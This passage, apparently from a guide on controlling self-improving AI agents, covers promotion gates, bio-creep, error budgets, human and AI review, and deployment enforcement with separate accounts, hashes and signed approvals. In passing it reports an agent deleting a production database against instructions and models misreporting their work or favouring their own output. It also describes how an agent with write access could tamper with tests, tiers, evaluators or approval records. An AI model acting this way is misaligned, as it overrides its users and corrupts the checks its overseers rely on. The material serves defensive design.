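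The held-out gate seems to have rejected few changes that fitted only the development questions, although Nakajima credits it with rejecting many. Of 44 candidate changes, one failed the static checks and 27 failed on the diagnostic questions. Only two of the remaining 16 failed on the held-out set, and the loop promoted the other 14.

One reason is that the threshold was zero, so a change could pass without improving held-out accuracy. Nakajima estimates that accuracy varies by about 0.02 to 0.04 between runs of the same agent. In the division that ended with a gain of 0.01, the loop promoted five prompt edits and one change to how the agent ranks retrieved text. The prompt edits had measured gains of 0.01, 0.07, 0.09, 0.00 and 0.01. The last edit fixed seven answers and broke six. It would have failed ZayxShawn's betting test, because seven wins can't turn $1 into $20, whatever order the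 wins and losses come in.

Multiple promotions were not harmful in themselves, since in another division the loop promoted four edits and the final version was the best, with a gain of 0.10. Nakajima proposes raising the threshold to about 0.02 and stopping when successive promotions no longer bring clear gains. Both would help, but 0.02 is at the bottom of the estimated noise range, so some useless changes would still pass. The loop also used the same 100 held-out questions for every promotion within a run, so the later results are less trustworthy. Nakajima recommends testing the final version on a third set that neither gate has used.

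### Bio-creep

An agent can also get worse through a series of small losses, each within the allowed margin. Drug researchers call the same problem bio-creep. A new drug may win approval because it is not much worse than the current one, and the next drug because it is not much worse than that one. After several approvals, the latest drug can be clearly worse than the original.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this risk in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, a response to an early FDA proposal for what became change control plans. They treat approval as a continuing series of hypothesis tests. Each test starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptable, and the policy approves it only if the data give enough evidence against that assumption. An acceptable version must be better on at least one measure and no more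 than a fixed margin worse on any other.

They define two kinds of error rate for the whole series:

- The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent period. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it, so a series of small declines counts as an error.
- The bad approval and benchmark ratios compare mistakes with real progress. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The ratios divide the number of bad approvals, and the number of false benchmarks, by one plus the number of benchmarks. They are more forgiving, because a developer who makes real improvements can afford more mistakes.

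Feng and colleagues chose to divide by the number of benchmarks rather than the number of approvals because a developer could inflate the approval count by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

One simulation measured software by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A developer kept submitting versions that were 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. The margin was five points. Under a policy that compared each version only with the latest approved one, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. Policies that controlled either error rate kept both measures close to 0.78.

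Comparing every version only with the original also had problems. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original was poor, so almost any later version could beat it, and the policy approved versions that lost earlier gains. Its final sensitivity was 0.749, compared with 0.799 under the stricter policies. Checking only against the latest version worked well here, reaching 0.801. A company can't know in advance which pattern its proposals will follow, so it should compare each new version with both the original and the best version so far.

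Stricter control also delays good changes. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged about 0.755 over the whole period under the controlled policies and 0.790 under a policy that approved everything. All the policies still ended at about 0.80.

The controls failed when the data shifted enough to change which version was better. In that simulation, a policy that controlled the bad approval count ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while the original version would have scored 0.773. The approved versions had looked better in the recent data but were worse on average. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before relying on such a policy, and suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years.

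Later work has clarified the problem but not solved it. Cai and colleagues extend their guarantee to changing tasks by subtracting an allowance for the total shift, but the company must be able to set an upper limit on that shift. If users respond to the update itself, the company needs this limit before it deploys the change. Wu, Yin and colleagues warn in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) that dividing time into periods, each with its own error allowance, is not enough, because the test data must still represent the tasks the agent will face. An invoice agent tested on last year's purchases may do badly after the company enters a new country, however strict its pass mark was.

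### Five edits that passed and a sixth that failed

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in an agent that edits its own harness. The agent handled simulated telecom customers and was scored on the percentage of tasks in which it followed the company's rules. In each of five consecutive rounds, the system added another reminder to the agent's instructions. The score rose from 89.5% to 100% after the first three reminders, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. The sixth reminder cut the score by 14 percentage points, to 80.7%.

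The gate was supposed to reject any edit that made the agent fail a task it had previously solved, but it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. Suppose the chance of success on one attempt falls from 95% to 70%. The chance of at least one success in two attempts falls only from 99.8% to 91%, so the gate will usually miss the drop. Several such drops can build up before any task fails the gate's check.

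Before the sixth edit, an automated critic noted that the previous five were all of the same kind, but it approved another because earlier predictions had mostly been right. The score had also already fallen 5.3 points below its peak. Comparing the agent with its best earlier version would have shown the drop, and a rule that stopped promotions after such a fall would have blocked the sixth reminder. The system recovered two rounds later by replacing the reminders with a structural change.

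A longer run, on 103 varied research questions, ended worse. A single evolving harness reached 73.8% in the fourth round but ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds. When the system kept several versions of the harness and sent each question to the version that had done best on similar ones, it finished at 87.4%. *HarnessX* measured every score on the same tasks that the system used to improve itself, so the 87.4% may not carry over to new questions. The drop to 49.5% is harder to dismiss because the agent got worse even on the tasks it was practising.

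### Error budgets

An error budget limits the chance of promoting even one useless change over a whole series of tests. The simplest version divides the budget equally among the proposals. If the company expects 20 proposals and will accept a 5% chance of promoting at least one useless change, each proposal gets 0.25%.

When the number of proposals is unknown, the allowance can shrink each time. Wu and colleagues give this schedule, where B is the total budget and k is the number of the test:

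αₖ = B / [k(k + 1)]

With B = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. The tester must set aside each allowance before seeing any results, and must also count tests that fail or stop early. Restarting the software must not reset the count, and the agent must not have access to the budget or any other part of the gate.

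The price is that good changes find it harder to pass. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a simple test will detect a true gain of μ with probability of at least 1 − β if the number of cases n satisfies:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

This test needs about 7,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.05 with a 5% allowance, and about 13,100 with the tenth allowance in the schedule. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many cases. More efficient tests can use fewer cases, but they also need more to detect smaller gains.

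The experiments in *Statistical Gödel Machines* suggest that a budget isn't always worthwhile. Choosing a numerical program's settings based on eight trial cases led to at least one useless or harmful promotion in 76.5% of simulated runs. A budgeted test made no such mistakes in 2,000 runs, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test with a 5% allowance for each candidate also made no mistakes and used slightly fewer evaluations than the budgeted test. In other simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a bad promotion from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the bad promotions it prevented would have had no effect, and it also blocked some useful changes.

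*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a coding agent with a built-in fixed error budget. With one strong model, the agent solved four more of 52 programming tasks than a control version did, and with another it solved five more. Those gains came from a suite of mechanisms, so they do not show whether the budget helped.

A budget therefore makes most sense for changes where even one useless promotion would matter, such as those that give the agent more authority. A 5% allowance for each change is probably enough when the changes are minor and easy to undo.

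### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error budget | Lucky passes in a long series of tests | Good changes become harder to approve |
| Fresh held-out set | Changes that fit a familiar test | Needs new cases with reliable answers |
| Periodic test against old versions | Small losses that add up | Finds the decline only after promotion |
| Cap on active rules | Rules that conflict or crowd the prompt | The right number is a guess |

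Testing on new held-out cases exposes gains that exist only on a test set developers have already used. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier whose second proposed update gained 0.43 percentage points on the development images. The gain vanished when they compared the update with the current version on 25,000 new random draws from a separate pool, so they kept the current version. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) offers ways to reuse a test set while controlling errors when new cases are scarce. Developers learn about a test set from each result, but the tester can slow this by revealing less, for example by reporting only whether a change passed.

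Each small loss may be within the margin, so bio-creep can still occur when every change is tested on fresh cases. Periodically comparing the current agent with the original and the best earlier version can reveal the total loss. The comparison won't show which change caused it, so the team may have to switch off recent changes one at a time.

A cap on active rules addresses harm that tests of single changes miss, such as the decline in one Self-Healing Harness run as its approved rules accumulated. Nakajima suggests a limit on total prompt length for a similar reason. None of these studies establishes how high the limit should be. Guardrails should not count towards the cap, or staff would have a reason to remove one to make room for a new rule.

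The invoice company can combine all four remedies. It receives 10,000 new invoices a month, so it can easily get fresh test cases once someone has checked a sample of the clerks' decisions. Suppose it expects ten tier 3 proposals a year and accepts a 5% chance of promoting at least one useless change. Splitting that 5% evenly gives each proposal 0.5%, which raises the target in the betting test from $20 to $200. A candidate would then need 14 wins in a row instead of eight. Tier 2 changes could keep the $20 target.

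Every three months, the company could run the current agent, the original and the best version so far on the same recent invoices. If the current agent is worse than either by more than a given margin, promotions should stop until the team finds the cause. The company might also start with a cap of 50 learned rules and lower it if the agent does better with fewer. The chief financial officer and head of engineering, who control the gate, should set these numbers before any proposal arrives.

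## Reviewing the evidence and deciding

A change that clears the pass mark has probably improved the agent's score without causing harm the tests could detect. Someone still has to judge whether the company wants the new behaviour, whether the change applies to the right cases, and what the tests left out.

The redraft of the invented 2% rule accepts price differences of up to $25 per invoice, and it might pass every test on fresh invoices. But the head of accounts payable might notice that both the rule and the tests treat each invoice separately. A vendor that sends 200 invoices a month could add $24 to each one and collect an extra $4,800. If the 4,000 qualifying invoices come from 400 vendors, a second limit of $50 per vendor per month would cut the largest possible loss from $100,000 to $20,000 and still allow the occasional rounding error. Both versions pass the tests, so the choice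 between them depends on how much the company is willing to lose to save its clerks' time.

### Working through a review

An approver can take the evidence package in this order:

1. Read the edit before the proposer's summary of it, and write one sentence on what the agent will do differently.
2. Ask whether the company would want the change if it worked perfectly. If not, reject it without reading further.
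3. Look at a few real cases that only just meet the change's conditions and a few that narrowly fail to. Consider who else might meet those conditions next year.
4. Open some of the recorded cases, including successes, and compare them with the summary.
5. List what the tests left out, such as rare situations, people who may exploit the change, and other systems that use the agent's output.
6. Weigh the worst plausible loss against the benefit, and check that the rollback plan would repair that loss.
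7. Decide, and write down the reasons before talking to any other approver.

Approvers read the edit first because a summary can mislead. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where AI code reviewers trusted a misleading description of a change, and people can make the same mistake. Summaries also leave things out. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The magazine Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine AI systems wrote 135 papers on open scientific problems. About 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because the systems described work they had not done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the systems' logs, and an approver would discover the contradiction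 only by opening the logs.

Where a change needs two approvers, they should judge it separately and then discuss their judgments. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence but stayed near chance for those held with weak or medium confidence. Some of the disagreements arose because one person had misread the text.

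Approvers should therefore record how confident they are. An unsure approver can do more than guess between yes and no:

| Decision | When it fits | Reasons to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The company wants the change, and the evidence covers its main risks | The expected benefit, the harm the company accepts, and any gap in the evidence |
| Narrow | The change is right for some of its cases | Which cases to exclude, and why |
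| Trial | Past cases cannot settle the question, and any harm would be small and repairable | What the trial should find out, its limits, its end date, and the result that would stop it |
| Reject | The company does not want the change, or the harm outweighs the benefit | The objection, and whether new evidence could answer it |
| Escalate | The approver lacks the knowledge or authority to decide, or has a personal interest | The exact question for the next person, and the approver's own view |

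A narrowed change is a new draft and has to go back through testing. The head of accounts payable would choose "narrow" for the $25 rule and might write that vendors could exploit a limit that applies only to single invoices. "Looks good" would be an inadequate reason for approval, because nobody could tell later whether the approver had thought about vendors. Reasons for rejection are just as useful, since the agent may propose the same rule again next month.

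### What happened when one company's code doubled

The best recent evidence on how people review under pressure comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each developer completed. They came close in the tenth month. By then the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

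The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of all pull requests, down from about 39%, and continued to approve about half of all pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their silent approvals doubled. People seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and handled the extra requests by clicking "approve".

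The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so there was more for reviewers to find. The pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people check less carefully as requests pile up. But He and colleagues did not observe how reviewers read the code, and a silent approval may still follow a careful reading that found no problems.

In this study, overload seems a better explanation than automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. Reviewers did not appear to examine AI-written code less than other code, as they would if they trusted it too readily. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, were no less likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion. However, the label was not random and may have marked more complicated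 work.

### What the revert rate can show

Despite the thinner reviews, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, not that the missing reviews had been worthless.

The revert rate counts only problems that someone notices and chooses to fix by undoing the change. Developers often write a further fix instead, so He and colleagues also looked for those. In the week after completing an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were just busier. The data did not show whether each fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

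Reverts also miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. And the study did not compare similar changes with and without careful human review. The revert rate may have stayed flat because human reviewers had been catching few of the faults that lead to reverts, or because the AI reviewers made up for the lost human attention.

How often staff withdraw a change would tell a company even less about a learned rule than about a program. A faulty program may crash within minutes, but a rule that overpays each vendor by $20 produces no error message and may draw no complaints. An invoice company that judged its approvers by how often staff withdrew a rule would give them good scores if nobody checked the payments.

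### DORA and the case for independent approval

DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google, is often cited against formal approval. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that, in DORA's surveys, approval by a manager or board outside the team correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and again found no sign that the processes reduced failures. The researchers recommended review by colleagues, backed by automated tests.

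DORA's 2023 report associated faster code reviews with 50% higher delivery performance. Its 2025 research found that teams using more AI released more software, but their releases were less stable. That makes the old advice harder to apply, since it relied on colleagues having time to review each other's work.

The surveys show correlations, and a company with fragile systems may set up a board because its changes keep failing. The surveys also count failures that disrupt a service and need a repair, so they do not measure fraud, conflicts of interest or a policy that nobody with authority chose, which are the main reasons for requiring independent approval. For example, they would not count a release as failed if the agent quietly started overpaying vendors.

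The two positions are close, because review by a colleague still leaves the decision to someone other than the proposer. DORA's findings are evidence against using approvers who are too far from the work to judge it, such as a weekly board that sees one line about each of 40 changes. The head of accounts payable and the technical lead both know the work and are responsible for its results. A company that already has a change board could let it help write the approval criteria and leave individual decisions to people like these two.

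### Finding 384 hours

The agents in the Self-Healing Harness study proposed 2,306 rules. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take a person about 384 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work. If the automated tests ran first, the person would have to review only the 1,244 rules that passed, which would take about 207 hours.

Some proposed changes need more than ten minutes of review, which is about how long the researchers in *TASTE* had for each proposal, including discussion. Ten minutes is plenty for a change to a vendor's date format but not for a change to a payment rule.

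Risk tiers save the most time. Suppose 80% of the 1,244 rules belong in tier 1, 18% in tier 2 and 2% in tier 3. Software approves tier 1, and people check a random tenth of it afterwards. The work then looks like this:

| Work for people | Reviews | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3: 25 changes, two approvers each | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Tier 2: 224 changes | 224 | 10 | 37 |
| Tier 1: a random tenth of 995 changes | 100 | 10 | 17 |
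| Total | 374 | | 104 |

Each tier 3 change now gets two hours of attention, yet the total is about a quarter of the original 384 hours.

Sampling can show that a tier contains harmful changes, but it removes few of them. If 20 of the 995 tier 1 changes are harmful, a sample of 100 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. On average, though, it will include only two of the 20, and the other 18 will stay in force. When a sample contains a harmful change, someone should search the rest of the tier for similar ones.

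Batching saves time because the reviewer has to learn the background only once per group. If the tier 2 changes came in related groups of four and each group took 20 minutes, the 37 hours would fall to 19. However, the reviewer may approve one bad rule along with three good ones. Each change in a batch should therefore have its own decision and reason, and changes from different tiers should not share a batch.

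A limit on proposals is less popular but may be the best remedy after tiers. An agent that can have only 20 proposals open at a time has to merge duplicates and put its strongest ideas first. With fewer proposals, fewer useless ones also pass by luck. The agent may respond by packing several edits into one proposal, so the limit needs a rule that each proposal makes a single change. The limit also needs an exception for urgent fixes.

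If the work still exceeds the hours available, the company should slow the agent down. Otherwise, reviews tend to take longer, as He and colleagues show. Among the pull requests that people reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at its peak and still about 73 in 2026. Overall times at the company they studied recovered only because more changes skipped that kind of review.

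### How far AI reviewers can help

AI reviewers are already good at finding defects. Yang and colleagues built the CRBugBench test from old pull requests containing bugs that people later confirmed. The AI reviewer is given the original change, without being told that it contains a bug, and writes a ranked list of problems. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of the 1,000 open-source cases, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. The Claude Opus 5 reviewer also caught 64.2% of the bugs that the original review missed and that came to light only after the team had accepted the change.

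Results fell by up to 25.5% on 800 cases from one large company's private code, where reviewers more often needed to know about the wider project. Reviewing a company's learned rules probably requires similar context, because whether a rule is wrong may depend on a contract or custom that the edit does not mention. Reviewers also did worse on large, mixed changes. The test measures only how many known bugs a reviewer finds, not how many false alarms it raises.

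Deciding whether a proposal is worthwhile is a different skill, which *TASTE* tests in AI models. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had clearly and confidently preferred one, and asked models to pick the same one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error was about ten points either way. Reversing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

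The human figure is somewhat high because the researchers behind it had already talked in pairs and the test kept only clear preferences. In a reply to critics of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. The answer counted as correct is also only one expert's preference, since nobody carried out the research to see which proposal worked better.

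Judging a learned rule resembles this task in that no test can settle whether the company should want the rule, and sensible people may disagree. But an approver has much more to go on than the researchers did. The package includes replay results, the company has written policies, and later payments will show some of the consequences. Approvers also judge one proposal against a standard instead of choosing between two. *TASTE* is therefore a good reason to doubt an AI's opinion on whether a rule is desirable, but it is little evidence of whether the AI can spot an unintended match or a conflict with another rule.

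An AI reviewer should therefore mainly look for cases where the rule fails, and it should be able to run extra replays to find them.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Three approvals from similar models are therefore weaker evidence than three independent ones. An AI and a human overlapped only 5.1% of the time, and 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct, so the most useful pairing is probably one AI and one person.

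Even then, the person should form a view before reading the AI's review. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews shifted expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. But people do not always defer to an AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people involved in a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference. While 53.9% found the reviews useful, only 13.8% said that a review had changed their assessment of a paper, and 49.4% thought it had missed points that a human would have caught. These figures are self-reported, and people with automation bias may not notice that they have it.

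AI reviewers need separation of duties too. In the Carnegie Mellon test that Inc. Russia describes, GPT-6 Astra judged all the papers, including its own, and rated its own best. The verdict may be correct, since human scientists agreed with its quality judgments in roughly two-thirds of cases, but a company should still assign the review to a different model from the one that wrote the change. In tiers 2 and 3, the AI reviewer can send a proposal back or add questions to the package, but a person should give the approval. Someone should also read a sample of the proposals the AI sends back, because it may be blocking good ones.

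### Checking whether approvals mean anything

The signs that an approver has stopped reading are easy to misinterpret. A low rejection rate may just mean that the tests are good. If one in 20 of the changes that reach an approver deserves refusal, a careful approver still has a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of finding none to refuse among 40 changes, though the chance is practically zero among 200. It is better to compare approvers who handle similar changes, and to count decisions to narrow a change as well as outright rejections.

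Short review times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can read a tier 3 package in eight seconds, and 30 approvals in the last five minutes of a Friday need an explanation. A long time proves little, because the page may have been open during lunch. If the company sets a minimum time, people will leave the page open for that long. Written reasons are harder to fake. An approver who pastes the same sentence into every decision is probably not reviewing the evidence.

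Planting bad changes in the review queue directly tests whether reviewers catch them. CRBugBench offers a model, since it gives reviewers real past changes with known faults and does not tell them a fault exists. An invoice company could test its approvers the same way, using old drafts that failed, such as the 2% rule that ignored duplicate invoices and changes to bank details. The people who control the gate would prepare an ordinary-looking package, leave out the test results that exposed the fault, and add it to the queue. The deployment system must be unable to promote the planted change, even if everyone approves it.

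The company should also plant a few sound changes, because an approver who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the bad ones. Some faults can be visible in the edit, while others should require the approver to open a case or question the scope. After each decision, the organisers should tell the approver what was wrong with the change and ask what would have made it easier to see.

If approvers catch 14 of 20 planted changes, the sample is so small that the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. This result shows that some bad changes get through, but it is too imprecise to rank individual approvers. If the catch rate falls as the queue grows, the company should cut the number of proposals before blaming the approvers.

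## Enforcing approvals in the deployment system

An approver's refusal has no effect if someone can still put the change into production. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* describes how a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database during a code freeze in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but its credential worked in production as well as in development. The lecture's remedy is a check in code that rejects forbidden requests regardless of the model's output.

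An approval rule for learned changes needs the same treatment. The company can give one deployment account the only write access to production and program it to promote nothing without valid approvals. Other controls then have to ensure that those approvals are genuine and apply to the version going live:

| Step | Control |
|---|---|
| Propose | The agent's own account can submit a draft but cannot approve, merge or deploy it |
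| Test | A separate account runs tests that the agent cannot edit, and signs the results |
| Review | Repository rules call in the right reviewers and cancel their approval if the draft changes |
| Approve | Each approver signs a code that identifies the exact version |
| Register | A registry stores that version unaltered, with its status |
| Deploy | The deployment account checks the version against the signed approvals |
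| Run | Software compares what the agent has loaded with what people approved |

### What an "approved" status controls

In Amazon SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform, a new model version can have the status "PendingManualApproval" until someone approves or rejects it. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that, in projects built from AWS's templates, approving a version starts its deployment. Teams can easily roll back by changing an approved version to rejected, which deploys the latest version that is still approved.

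Code can set a model version's approval status from a test score, so the status does not show that a person made the decision. A rejected version can also be approved later without any change to the model. The company therefore has to restrict who can update the status. It also has to restrict who can deploy directly, since an engineer with access to the production endpoint could bypass the registry.

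MLflow, an open-source tool for managing models and prompts, stores each prompt version permanently and unchanged. Applications can load a prompt through an alias such as "production", which points to one version. MLflow's *Manage Prompt Lifecycles* describes how to move the alias to another version but includes no approval step. Whoever can move the alias can therefore promote a prompt. Loading the reserved alias "latest" is riskier because the application picks up each new version as soon as someone saves it.

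AWS Agent Registry, a catalogue of agents, tools and skills, became generally available in August (AWS, 2026). A record moves from draft to pending to approved, unless the company using the registry turns on automatic approval. But the status determines which records appear in search results, not which agents may run. Caylent, an AWS partner, also says that agents keep running in their existing environments. So an agent could keep using a skill after it has been rejected in the registry.

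AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* lists separate permissions for submitting a record and changing its status, so a company can prevent whoever submits a record from approving it. The guide's sample policy grants both permissions together, so a company that copied the policy would lose that separation.

Reltio, a data-management company, has something closer to a promotion gate for prompts. According to Reltio's *Agent states in Agent Builder*, a scan blocks a draft if it finds a security violation in the system prompt. The author cannot edit the draft while a reviewer has it, and nobody can alter a published version. Publishing therefore fixes the agent's definition, but any outside documents or data the agent may read later can still change.

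### Repository and deployment rules

Teams that keep prompts, rules and skills as files can use the controls they already have for code. GitHub's *About protected branches*, *About code owners* and *Deployments and environments* describe the main controls. Companies usually deploy from a protected branch, which is a line of development with restrictions on who can change it.

| Control | What it requires | What it does not stop |
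|---|---|---|
| Required reviews | A set number of approvals before a change joins the branch | The wrong people approving, if they have write access |
| Code owners | Approval from someone listed for the changed file | One owner approving alone when several are listed |
| Dismissal of old approvals | A new approval if the proposed change is altered | Anything, until someone turns the setting on |
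| Approval of the latest edit | Approval from someone other than the person who made that edit | Other reviewers' approvals of earlier drafts still counting |
| Status checks | A passing result from each required test | A false result from any account with write access, unless the check accepts results from only one app |
| Deployment reviewers | Approval from one of up to six listed people or teams | A proposer approving a deployment that somebody else started |

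The ban on self-review in the last row is optional, and it applies to whoever starts the deployment. If the head of accounts payable asks for a rule and an engineer starts the deployment, the head of accounts payable can still approve it in GitHub.

Listing two people as code owners and requiring two approvals does not ensure that both of them approve. If the company lists the technical lead and the head of accounts payable as owners of the payment rules, approvals from the technical lead and any other engineer with write access would be enough. It is better to make the technical lead the sole code owner and the head of accounts payable the sole deployment reviewer. Deployment reviewers need only read access, so the head of accounts payable would not need write access to the code. A deputy can replace either person on the list during an absence.

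The list of code owners needs an owner too, since anyone with write access can propose edits to it. GitHub uses the version already on the target branch, so a proposal cannot change its own reviewers, but once merged it could change who reviews later proposals. Errors in the file can also remove protection accidentally, because GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named person lacks write access.

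### Separate accounts for agents

An agent should have its own account rather than use a clerk's login, and that account should be able to do little besides submit proposals. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that automated workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person allows them, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators can remove this step to get test results sooner.

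A person who asks Copilot for a change can approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number. A company that runs its own agent may not get this protection. If the agent submits changes from its own account, the employee who requested them will look like any other reviewer. The company's software should record who made each request and stop that person from approving the resulting change.

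Copilot can now approve changes as well as write them. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval towards the required number. With the option on, a change could go through without anyone reading it in a repository that requires one approval. Administrators can limit the option to certain file paths, so a company might allow it for tier 1 files and exclude payment rules.

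### Approving exact content

The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that if approvals remain valid after the code changes, a developer can replace the approved code with something else. An attacker could then add dangerous code just before the merge. GitHub's setting for dismissing old approvals prevents this inside the repository, but someone could still alter the files between the repository and production.

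A hash makes such an alteration easy to detect. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code called a hash. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same hash. The system can hash the version that the approver reads, then hash the version about to go live, and refuse to deploy if the hashes differ.

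*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents, built at Amazon, that uses this method. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, but only a person can "bless" it for use. The blessing is a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, so editing any of them withdraws the approval. A hash for a learned change should likewise cover everything the change loads or calls. If an approved skill loads a plugin, hashing only the skill's text would let someone swap the plugin unnoticed.

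The approver then digitally signs a statement that contains the hash. The approver's private key creates the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone alters the statement, the check fails. The private key has to be inaccessible to the agent, because an agent running on the approver's laptop could otherwise sign in the approver's name. Even a genuine signature does not prove that the approver read the change.

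In UT Austin's design, the approval also contains the approver's identity, an expiry time and a nonce, a random value that the system accepts only once. Without the nonce, someone could reuse an old approval to bring back a rule the company has since withdrawn. The approval in the lecture's example expires after 15 minutes, which suits a single action. A learned change may have to wait for a scheduled release, so its approval might last a few days.

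The lecture also recommends rechecking the facts behind an approval just before acting on it. For a learned rule, these include which other rules are active. If five more rules went live after the tests, nobody has tested the new rule alongside them. An approval can include a hash of the active rule set so that the system sends the proposal back for testing if the set has changed. To avoid constant retesting, the company can test approved changes as a group and release them together once a week.

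### Attestations and model signing

Besides approvals, the deployment account needs evidence that the tests ran and that the package came from the reviewed files. Attestations, which are signed statements about a particular file or package, can provide this evidence. Legit Security describes in-toto, a framework for attestations, as using a signed document to attach information to the thing it describes. For a learned rule, the testing account might sign a statement that the version with a given hash passed a named set of tests. The deployment account would then check that the signature came from the testing account and that the hash matched the rule.

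Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a security framework that uses attestations, including provenance, which records where, when and how someone produced software. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025) added requirements for writing, reviewing and managing source code. At the highest of the four levels in its Source track, two trusted people must review every change to a protected branch. Two engineers could meet that requirement for the 2% rule without anyone from accounts payable reviewing it, so a company still needs its own list of approvers.

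Model signing applies the same method to weights. A model may consist of many large files, so the signing tool hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Before loading the model, the deployment system recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. Any adapter needs to be in the manifest too. A signature shows who released the weights and that nobody has altered them since, but a harmful model can have a valid signature.

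Customers who use a model through a vendor's service never receive the weights, so they cannot check them this way. They can request a fixed version where the vendor offers one, and regularly rerun their protected cases to look for changes in behaviour.

### Keeping the agent out of the gate

None of these checks is reliable if the agent can edit them. An agent with write access to the gate could move its proposal to a lower tier. If it could change the evaluator or test cases, it could raise its score without improving. If it could edit the promotion record, it could add a false approval or delete failed attempts.

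An agent with ordinary write access to a repository can sometimes bypass a required test. On GitHub, any account with write permission can report a required test as passed unless the company has tied that test to one app. A skipped test also counts as a pass, so an agent might avoid a test by changing the conditions under which it runs. The evaluator and test cases should be in a separate repository that the agent cannot write to, and the agent should not be able to see the final held-out cases.

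Eisenach and colleagues warn of a similar risk if an agent tries to improve L3M's own code. They wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that many of L3M's security checks have the required properties. A code change that breaks one of these proofs will not build, but an agent could weaken the statement being proved, and the weaker version might build. They conclude that someone other than the agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

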